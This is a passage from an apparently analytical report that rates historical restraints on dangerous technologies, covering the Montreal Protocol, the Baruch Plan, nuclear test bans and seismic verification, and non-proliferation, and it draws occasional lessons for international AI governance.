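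| Limits on heritable editing | Many countries, unevenly | Decades | One known breach, three children | Probably several years | Moderate |
| Opposition to mirror bacteria | No known builder, but few formal commitments | Since December 2024 | None known | None that anyone can show | Weak so far |

The recombinant DNA pause rates highly partly because its task was easy. It had to last only until biologists agreed on precautions, and the hazard turned out to be small. Nobody knows whether biologists would have paused for ten years, or held back from the experiments that led to recombinant insulin.

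The delay to heritable editing is the least certain entry in the table. He Jiankui's experiment shows that others could have attempted edited births by 2018, and CRISPR has become easier to use since then. No later attempts are known, which suggests that laws and norms have held people back, although the technique's faults and the alternative of embryo screening would have discouraged many would-be parents anyway.

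The rating for mirror bacteria is low more because of timing than because restraint has failed. If nobody could have built one before the mid-2030s, nobody can show before then that restraint caused a delay. Some scientists have already abandoned the goal, but they gave up little because no company or clinic yet depended on it. By contrast, opponents of heritable editing now face investors, and the flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 already had careers and publications in the field and stocks of the viruses.

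## The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals

Unlike mirror bacteria, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans around the world when chemists first suspected they were harmful. CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, are barely toxic and were cheap to make, yet governments have since got rid of nearly all of them.

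The ozone layer lies in the stratosphere and absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine atom can then repeat the cycle, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The loss is worst over Antarctica in spring. NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that a ring of winds there traps air cold enough for clouds to form, and that the cloud particles help chlorine destroy ozone.

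### From spray cans to a treaty

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone. They relied on laboratory chemistry and calculation, since nobody had yet observed any loss. American shoppers still began to avoid aerosol cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs as a propellant in nearly all of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, but most of Europe did much less. Spray cans were the easiest use to give up because other propellants were available and often cheaper. World production of CFCs fell for a few years, then rose again in the 1980s as other uses grew.

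In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals. Two months later the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over one of its stations had fallen by more than a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, negotiators had strong reasons to suspect these chemicals, but scientists were still arguing about the hole's cause. Aircraft measurements that tied it firmly to chlorine came out two weeks later.

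### How the treaty works

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) initially set modest requirements. Industrialised members had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20% below that level and, by the end of the 1990s, to 50% below. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. The treaty weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a government could make its cuts wherever they cost least.

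Members could tighten this schedule without negotiating a new treaty. If they cannot agree unanimously on stricter limits for a chemical already on the list, a large majority can adopt limits that bind everyone. They soon used this power. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it, as LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* notes. A state could therefore join the treaty and ignore every later addition, but the trade rules discourage this. Members may not trade in controlled chemicals with non-members or import certain products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. The treaty's article on trade, as published by its administrative office, the Ozone Secretariat,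 treats a state that has not accepted the controls on a chemical as a non-member for that chemical. It also exempts non-members that can show they comply with the controls, so the restrictions penalize continued use rather than the failure to sign.

Poorer countries with low consumption got ten extra years to make each cut. In 1990 members also set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay to convert factories and train technicians. In Kigali in November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier rounds. This was down from a record $965 million in the previous three-year round, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's own technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion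 to $1.69 billion, so the agreed sum is little more than half the lower estimate.

Members can also exempt a use that is necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, if no practical alternative exists. This mainly helped people with asthma, whose inhalers used CFCs for years after the general ban. Without such exemptions, a few uses that were hard to replace could have delayed the whole phase-out.

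### What the trade ban does to a country's choice

A small country deciding whether to join the Montreal Protocol might find that replacing its CFCs would cost 10, in any unit of money, while the ozone protection from its own cut would be worth only 2 to its people. It benefits from other countries' cuts whether it joins or not. Without a trade ban, joining is worth 2 − 10 = −8 and staying out is worth 0, so the country stays out.

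Now suppose its trade in CFCs and products containing them is worth 40, and members account for a share *s* of that trade. If it stays out, it loses its trade with members, 40*s*. If it joins, it loses its trade with the remaining outsiders, 40(1 − *s*), on top of the 8.

| Members' share of trade | Join, no ban | Stay out, no ban | Join, with ban | Stay out, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −8 | 0 | −38 | −10 |
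| 75% | −8 | 0 | −18 | −30 |

With these invented figures, joining is the better choice once members account for more than 60% of the trade. Below that level, the ban discourages countries from joining, because a country that joins early cuts itself off from most of its trading partners. The Protocol dealt with this problem by taking effect only once at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. A fund that pays the whole conversion cost of 10 also helps, lowering the threshold from 60% to 47.5%.

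The order in which countries joined suggests that both the trade ban and the money mattered. China and India had known about the ban since 1987 but joined only in 1991 and 1992, after richer countries had agreed to pay. South Korea also joined in 1992, but it depended heavily on exports of electronics and other manufactured goods, so the threat of lost sales probably mattered more there.

### What happened to CFCs and the ozone layer

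The world made about a million tonnes of CFCs a year in the late 1980s. Industrialised countries ended production for ordinary uses by 1996, though some, such as Russia, finished later. Developing countries were due to follow by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the Ozone Secretariat says that its parties have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

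The ozone layer recovers much more slowly than CFC production falls, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the next full assessment as due at the end of 2026.

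The size of the hole in any one year is weak evidence about recovery. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since the early 1990s (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Scientists at NOAA and NASA attribute its size to an unusually strong ring of winds, and one of them estimates that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chemical levels were still as high as in 2000. Chemical levels are a better measure of the treaty's effect. The concentration of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way from its peak to its level before the hole appeared.

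Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the main replacements for CFCs, contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but many of them warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing them under the treaty in 2009, and governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to reduce them in stages. The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) describes India's schedule: a freeze in 2028 and a first cut of 10% in 2032, rising to 85% by 2047. Full compliance worldwide could avoid 0.3°C to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

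### The illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 makes the bubbles in insulating foam. After all legal production for foam ended in 2010, emissions should have kept falling as the CFC-11 left in old foam and equipment leaked out. In 2018 scientists reported that since 2012 the amount in the air had fallen only about half as fast as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, which suggested that someone was making it again.

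Measurements from two monitoring stations, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, helped researchers find the source. When the wind blew from eastern China, the stations recorded higher spikes of CFC-11 than they had before. Researchers used weather models to trace the air back and estimate what emissions would produce those spikes. They found that eastern China's emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. They could not locate the rest, partly because few stations were downwind of other likely sources.

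The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile asked Chinese foam makers which chemicals they used. Many said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders. Axios' *UN report* (2023) says that emissions have fallen significantly since 2018. But foam traps much of its gas for decades, so the factories must have used more CFC-11 than the stations detected, and some of it has yet to escape.

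This was a better outcome than under the biological weapons treaty, because outsiders detected the violation from abroad and it stopped within a few years. Like that treaty, the Montreal Protocol has no standing inspectorate, and governments report their own figures. But CFC-11 escapes into the air, lasts for decades and has no natural source, so anyone with a good enough instrument can check the total. Even so, scientists took about six years to report the increase. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that WMO now fears losing the ability to track the recovery. The Kigali meeting in November 2026 discussed new stations in regions that lack them and stronger measures against illegal trade, but reached no decision on either.

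The treaty does not limit chemicals that manufacturers use up as ingredients for other products, and this exemption may do more damage than the illegal factories did. According to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), governments allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5% of these chemicals would escape and that production would decline. Reimann's team estimates that 3.6% typically escapes, and production has risen. If that continues, ozone over the middle latitudes could recover about seven years late.

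### Treaty design, substitutes or DuPont?

One explanation for the phase-out is that companies could sell substitutes. DuPont, an American company that was the world's largest CFC producer, might profit from a ban if its substitutes were better than its rivals'. CFCs were a small part of its business, and a worldwide rule would stop foreign competitors from undercutting it by selling CFCs.

The dates only partly support this. DuPont had worked on substitutes in the 1970s but cut the research back around 1980, when further regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and it supported international limits. But it still opposed a complete phase-out in early March 1988, six months after the treaty was signed. It changed its position later that month, after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was declining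 over the northern hemisphere too. Commercial interest helps explain why the cuts became so much deeper after 1987, but not why governments began them.

The treaty was also partly responsible for the substitutes. Most of the new refrigerants cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them without a deadline that applied to their competitors too. Once companies had the deadline, they often found alternatives faster than expected, and some electronics firms learned to do without CFC solvents. A scientist quoted by SciTechDaily says companies in today's chemical industry are usually quite willing to consider alternatives, since thousands of other chemicals could do the job.

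The United States also had an economic reason to act, because its officials estimated that preventing skin cancer was worth far more than replacing CFCs would cost, even if no other country joined. This explains why the United States led, but not why countries with less to gain joined. Most plausibly, the health threat and the prospect of substitutes made a first agreement possible, and the treaty's design then turned a 50% cut by some states into a near-total phase-out by all.

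A general capability such as AGI would be much harder to phase out than ozone-destroying chemicals were. People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and did not care which gas kept it cold, so a substitute could remove the danger and keep the benefit. The benefits and dangers of AGI may come from the same broad ability, so an equally capable substitute could be equally dangerous. Narrow AI systems might replace AGI for some tasks, but not all.

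A trade ban is less likely to work when staying out of the treaty gives a country an advantage over its rivals. A country that kept its CFCs gained little more than cheaper refrigerators. If staying out had instead brought a military or economic lead worth 50 in the example above, then even with every other country in the treaty, staying out would have been worth 50 − 40 = 10 and joining −8, so the ban would have failed. Proposed AI treaties would need a heavier penalty, or a way to make the lead less valuable. The ban also differs from export controls meant to keep a rival behind, because its purpose was to get outsiders to join.

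### Rating the phase-out

The Montreal Protocol was a strong restraint. It covers every country, and its controls have no end date. They must hold until the 2060s for the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover. Leakage has been small compared with the million tonnes of ozone-destroying chemicals that the world once made each year, though this is true only if members deal with the ingredients that the treaty exempts. Smugglers also sold CFCs in rich countries in the 1990s.

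Because CFCs were already in use, counterfactual delay has to be measured against how their use would have changed without controls. NOAA cites an extreme scenario in which uncontrolled use of ozone-depleting substances grows by 3–3.5% a year, which would have multiplied it three- to fourfold over the forty years from 1986. Actual growth might have been much slower, but CFCs were cheap and unlikely to disappear without controls. The American aerosol ban of 1978 was a moderate success on its own. It permanently ended one large use in one country, but within a decade growth elsewhere had cancelled out the fall in world production.

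## The Baruch Plan and the nuclear test bans

The Montreal Protocol started with modest cuts, which governments tightened once they found they could meet them. In 1946 the United States tried the opposite approach with nuclear energy. It proposed that an international authority take over everything that could lead to a bomb, and that the United States eventually give up its own weapons. The talks collapsed within months. The nuclear powers later agreed to the much smaller step of limiting test explosions, and they extended those limits as scientists got better at detecting explosions from abroad.

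### The plan for international ownership

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee on nuclear energy, led by his deputy Dean Acheson and by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted its plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants thought inspections alone would not be enough. The same uranium plant can supply a power station or a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what its owners intended. If no state could lawfully own such a plant, finding a state-owned one would prove a violation.

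The Acheson–Lilienthal report therefore proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium mines, refineries and dangerous plants. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no state could seize most of them if the arrangement broke down. States could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb. The United States would hand over its factories and bombs in stages. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the scheme relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

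President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN, and soon regretted it. Baruch told the UN on 14 June that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly by atomic attack, and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto it. He left mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have read the survey, then withdrawn and kept its bombs.

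Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on nuclear weapons that would require states to destroy their stocks within three months of its taking effect. Only the United States had any bombs at the time. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, so the abstentions defeated it.

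### Could any version have succeeded?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Baruch's stand on the veto was probably not an important one. Critics at the time, including Acheson, pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would be war, which no voting rule could prevent or guarantee. Baruch could have given way on the veto without losing much, but that would not have settled the order in which each side gave things up.

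The order of the steps mattered because the Soviet Union had little to bargain with. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, said that its only leverage was American ignorance of its uranium and its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to disclose both at once. If the deal then failed, the Soviet Union could not take the information back. The original Acheson–Lilienthal plan was fairer in other ways, but it too left giving up the American bombs until last and set no date for the United States to stop making them.

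A more even exchange would still have faced the problem of inspection. An agreement is possible only if each side can tolerate the inspections that the other needs to rule out a secret programme. That was not the case in 1946, because inspectors who could find a hidden Soviet plant would also have found targets for American bombers, and Stalin opposed foreign missions of any kind.

Stalin also wanted his own bomb, and he committed the Soviet Union to building one after Hiroshima. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. That recollection is late, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but Gromyko's claim fits what Stalin did. Many American officials were no more eager for a deal, because they expected their monopoly to last for years and wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe.

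Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required a very different world, such as one in which Stalin had died in 1945 or both countries already had the bomb. They also consider an attack, which some American generals wanted to launch before the Soviet Union had a bomb. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and little idea where to drop them. A smaller deal would probably have failed too. A ban on testing, for example, would have left the United States with a proven weapon and the Soviet Union without one.

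The negotiations did not delay nuclear weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept working on them throughout. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the two countries together had more than 10,000 warheads.

### The moratorium of 1958–1961

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested hydrogen bombs, and the public was alarmed about fallout. Fallout contains strontium-90, which behaves like calcium and collects in children's bones. The three countries set off more than 100 nuclear explosions that year. They stopped in early November, without signing an agreement or accepting inspections, while their diplomats discussed a permanent ban in Geneva.

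The pause lasted almost three years. In December 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound, though it would give notice before testing. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. It carried out nearly 60 tests by the end of the year, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest explosion people have ever made. The United States resumed testing within weeks, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out almost 180 tests, more than in any other year.

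A series that large takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing while its diplomats were still negotiating. Weapons laboratories had also kept designing throughout the pause and had a backlog of designs to test. This is an overhang, in which progress accumulates during a pause and is put to use quickly when the pause ends. The moratorium postponed tests by up to three years, but the nuclear powers then caught up on much of the testing they had missed.

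### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Tests in the air scatter radioactive debris across borders, so other countries can detect them without inspectors. A deep underground test may release almost no debris, so the best evidence from far away is ground shaking. The Geneva negotiators therefore needed a way to tell explosions from earthquakes.

An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the first movement at every seismometer is a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the first movement is a push in some places and a pull in others. Earthquakes also produce stronger surface waves, which arrive later. Seismologists therefore compare two magnitudes, one based on the early waves that pass through the Earth (m_b) and one based on the surface waves (M_s). At the same m_b, an earthquake often has an M_s about one unit higher, which means its surface waves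 are about ten times as large. Depth also helps distinguish them, since nobody can place a bomb tens of kilometres down. In a small event, however, background noise can hide both the first movement and the surface waves.

In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides agreed that about 170 stations around the world could monitor a ban on explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, but they had data from very few underground tests. New American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so many more earthquakes would look like a 5-kiloton bomb. American scientists also calculated that a state could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique they called decoupling.

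Inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious events to drill for radioactive material, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many visits to allow. The United States first wanted about 20 a year and eventually came down to seven. The Soviet Union offered three and regarded any more than that as spying.

The number of visits mattered less than the number of events that seismologists could not identify. Suppose, using invented figures, that there were 70 such events a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 10% chance of visiting the right one with seven visits and a 4% chance with three. If better seismology identified 60 of the events as earthquakes, three visits would give a 30% chance. Research could therefore raise the chance of finding a test more than the four extra visits in dispute would.

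That research was not ready in 1963, so the treaty the governments signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It ended the banned kinds of tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. France and China refused to join and together carried out more than 60 atmospheric tests, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Fallout still dropped sharply. Weapons development slowed much less, because the superpowers moved their tests underground. About three-quarters of the roughly 2,000 tests before 1996 were underground, most of them after the 1963 treaty.

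### Vela and the 150-kiloton limit

In 1959 an American panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended a large research programme on detecting underground explosions. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency then set up Vela, which funded seismology, satellites and other ways to detect nuclear tests. Seismologists had used different instruments, which made their records hard to compare. Vela paid for about 120 stations with identical equipment in some 60 countries. Foreign scientists had their own reason to run the stations because the records also helped them study earthquakes.

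Vela also tested decoupling. In 1964 American scientists exploded a 5-kiloton bomb in a salt formation in Mississippi, and two years later set off a much smaller one in the cavity it had left. The cavity weakened the signal about seventyfold. At that rate, a 1-kiloton test would look like a 14-tonne blast, which mining companies set off routinely. To muffle a larger test, a state would need to dig a far larger cavity without anyone noticing. The experiment confirmed that states could hide tests, but mainly small ones.

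Vela is the clearest case in nuclear history of people developing a protective technology to make an agreement possible. Governments could sign the 1963 treaty without Vela because the treaty required so little new science, and the first Vela satellites were launched a week after it took effect. Vela's research mattered more for later limits on underground tests, because seismometers outside a country could detect its explosions without revealing its other military secrets. The research therefore narrowed the gap between the access one side needed and the access the other would allow, which had defeated the Baruch Plan.

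In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, starting in March 1976. The limit ended the largest underground tests, but the United States carried out several tests above 150 kilotons in the last months before it took effect. Testing below the limit continued, and designers could test parts of a large weapon at reduced power. A companion treaty applied the same limit to explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals, because these could also be used to test warheads.

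The limit required seismologists to measure an explosion's power as well as detect it. Magnitude *m* rises with the logarithm of the power *Y* in kilotons:

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

The constant *a* depends on the rock. The hot rock deep below the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the old, cold rock below the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. If *b* is 0.8 and the Soviet rock adds 0.4 to every magnitude, a formula based on Nevada will overestimate Soviet explosions by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 470 kilotons.

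American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and the dispute held up the treaty in the Senate into the 1980s, as Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. Many seismologists thought the officials had used the wrong correction for the rock. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, using sensors buried near the bomb. The treaty took effect in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed. Both sides had said they would observe the limit in the meantime, and nobody has proved a deliberate violation.

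### The comprehensive ban

The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992. In 1996 the UN adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions of any size. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), a Russian newspaper article marking the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, counts just over ten tests since then. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

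By the summer of 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and 179 had ratified it, but it was still not in force. It requires ratification by all 44 states that had nuclear weapons or reactors when negotiators drew up the list. Any one of them can therefore hold it up, which no single state could have done to the Montreal Protocol. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

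The treaty's network of monitoring stations is already running. It has seismometers and sensors for underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive material. The radioactivity sensors matter because seismology cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a large chemical one. Kommersant points out that until the treaty takes effect, states have no legal duty to share their stations' data and nobody can order an on-site inspection.

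Weapons work has moved to computer simulations and experiments too small to start a chain reaction, both of which the treaty allows. These methods are most useful to states with plenty of data from past tests, and the United States carried out about half of all tests. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports a consensus among specialists that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up. The ban therefore preserves an American lead, which helps explain why American governments have observed a treaty that the Senate has never approved.

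In October 2025 President Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, claiming that Russia and China were testing in secret. He gave the order to the Pentagon, which doesn't test nuclear explosives. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that his vice-president and defence secretary did not make clear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. Vladimir Putin replied that Russia would follow any full American test with its own, and had its Arctic test site prepared. In September 2026 Russia said it was still observing its moratorium.

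The claims about secret tests concern explosions so small or well muffled that seismic data may not confirm or rule them out. The United States has set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test, hoping to better detect the kind China allegedly conducts (Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Scientists are still working on this detection problem more than sixty years after Vela began.

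### The end of New START

The United States and Russia also lost their last limits on the size of their arsenals when New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty, signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with on-site inspections. Russia had offered to keep the numerical limits for another year, but says it got no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The United States did not want to restrict itself while China was expanding its arsenal.

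*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, Kommersant wrote that for the first time since the 1970s the two countries had no arms-control treaty, unofficial understanding or negotiation, so any such deal had probably lapsed. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war remained.

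Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their declaration set no deadline or format for the talks and did not commit them to a new treaty (Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*). China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts limits. Like the Soviet Union in 1946, China sees a proposed limit as a way to keep it behind.

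### What AI governance writers take from this history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. Many treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues, for instance, conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to secure American dominance, and that rivals will reject AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more hopeful and revive the idea of international control from the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

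Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts, shows which past mistakes to avoid and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. That is reasonable, but it is much easier to get a proposal heard than to get rivals to accept it. The Acheson–Lilienthal report came months after two cities had been destroyed, which gave it a better chance of a hearing than most proposals, and it still failed. *Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, describes the power that states give up in arms control as largely symbolic, but this was untrue in 1946, when the plan would have taken away America's only bombs and exposed the Soviet Union's most secret sites.

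Hatz's review gives the test bans little attention, although they support one of its more practical ideas. Scharre and Lamberth propose limits on specific, well-defined military uses of AI that both sides want to restrict and can verify. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) likewise suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly. The history of testing supports this, since governments first agreed to ban the tests that were easiest to detect. But the superpowers then moved to the kind of testing they had left out, which shows the drawback of a partial limit.

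The 150-kiloton limit is a useful precedent for rules that apply only to AI models above some level of capability. Inspectors cannot measure general capability directly, so such rules often use training compute instead, much as seismologists used magnitude to estimate explosive power. An inaccurate conversion can lead regulators to accuse a lawful developer of a violation or to miss a dangerous model. Regulators would have to keep revising an AI threshold because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, whereas seismologists could correct for the rock at a test site once and rely on the result.

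Zaidi and Dafoe point to a difference that could make any such limit harder to accept. A nuclear power gains little from extra weapons once it can be sure of retaliating after an attack, but nobody has identified a similar point for AI, so a leading developer might never feel that it had enough. AI governance also lacks an equivalent of the seismometer. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks monitoring chips could make verification manageable if governments prepare the methods in advance, as Vela did for nuclear testing.

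### Rating

| Restraint | Coverage | Duration | Leakage | Counterfactual delay | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | None | Never took effect | Not applicable | None | Weak |
| Testing moratorium, 1958–61 | All three nuclear powers, but not France | Under three years | Design work continued | Up to three years for tests, partly made up afterwards | Moderate |
| Partial ban, 1963 | Three nuclear powers, but not France or China | Since 1963 | Testing moved underground | Lasting for tests in the air, slight for weapons | Moderate on fallout, weak on weapons |
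| 150-kiloton limit, 1974 | United States and Soviet Union | Since 1976 | No proven violations, but smaller tests continued | Not shown for weapons | Weak |
| Comprehensive ban and national moratoria | Nearly every capable state, mostly by choice | Three decades | Just over ten tests, plus disputed claims of tiny ones | Probably long for new designs | Moderate |

The comprehensive ban falls just short of a strong rating because the end of the Cold War would have reduced testing anyway, and both superpowers had stopped testing before the treaty existed. China is the best evidence that the ban has delayed new weapons. It has carried out only about 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, and would have had good reason to continue testing.

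## Stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons

The test bans mostly restricted states that already had nuclear weapons. Governments have also tried to keep other states from getting them, and most states that considered a bomb do not have one today. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 states that at least explored a weapons programme. Sixteen or seventeen of them launched one (published summaries of the paper differ), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. South Africa later gave its weapons up, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal.

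In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Comparing that forecast with today's nine nuclear-armed states overstates the success of policy, because such forecasts were based largely on how many states could build a bomb, and some of those, such as Canada, never seriously tried. Bleek's figures are more useful for working out when states stop. Nearly half of the states that showed an interest in nuclear weapons never launched a programme, and about six in ten of those that launched one finished it.

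Some states gave up nuclear weapons by choice, many of them by joining a treaty that also bound their neighbours. Others stopped because a protector or an enemy forced them to.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a bomb before 1967. These five promised not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. A member can withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

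An essay on the history site Bunk calls the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "more signal than barrier" in its early years, because it lacked effective verification and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out. France and China did not join until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, carries out the inspections, which resemble a financial audit. A state declares its plants and the uranium and plutonium in them. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. For each period they calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

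MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A figure other than zero may come from measurement error rather than a loss or a false record. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors could measure it to within 1%, as much as 80 kilograms could go missing without the inspectors being sure. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for a bomb, so it also relies on the seals and cameras. These methods don't help if a state builds a plant without declaring it.

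The treaty also lets members lawfully come close to building a bomb. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) points out that it guarantees access to peaceful technology without explicitly mentioning a right to enrich uranium. Enrichment, usually done by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 140 uranium atoms in total for each atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 3.67%, a typical level for power stations, contains about 27, and uranium enriched to 60% contains fewer than two. Most of the work is removing the other atoms, so a plant has done roughly 70% of the work for weapons-grade uranium (about 90%) when it reaches 3.67%, and about 99% when it reaches 60%.

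### South Africa's choice

Wellerstein records in *Proliferation, Nuclear* that South Africa built a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s. The country had six bombs, made with uranium it had enriched itself. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction soon after he took office in 1989. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993.

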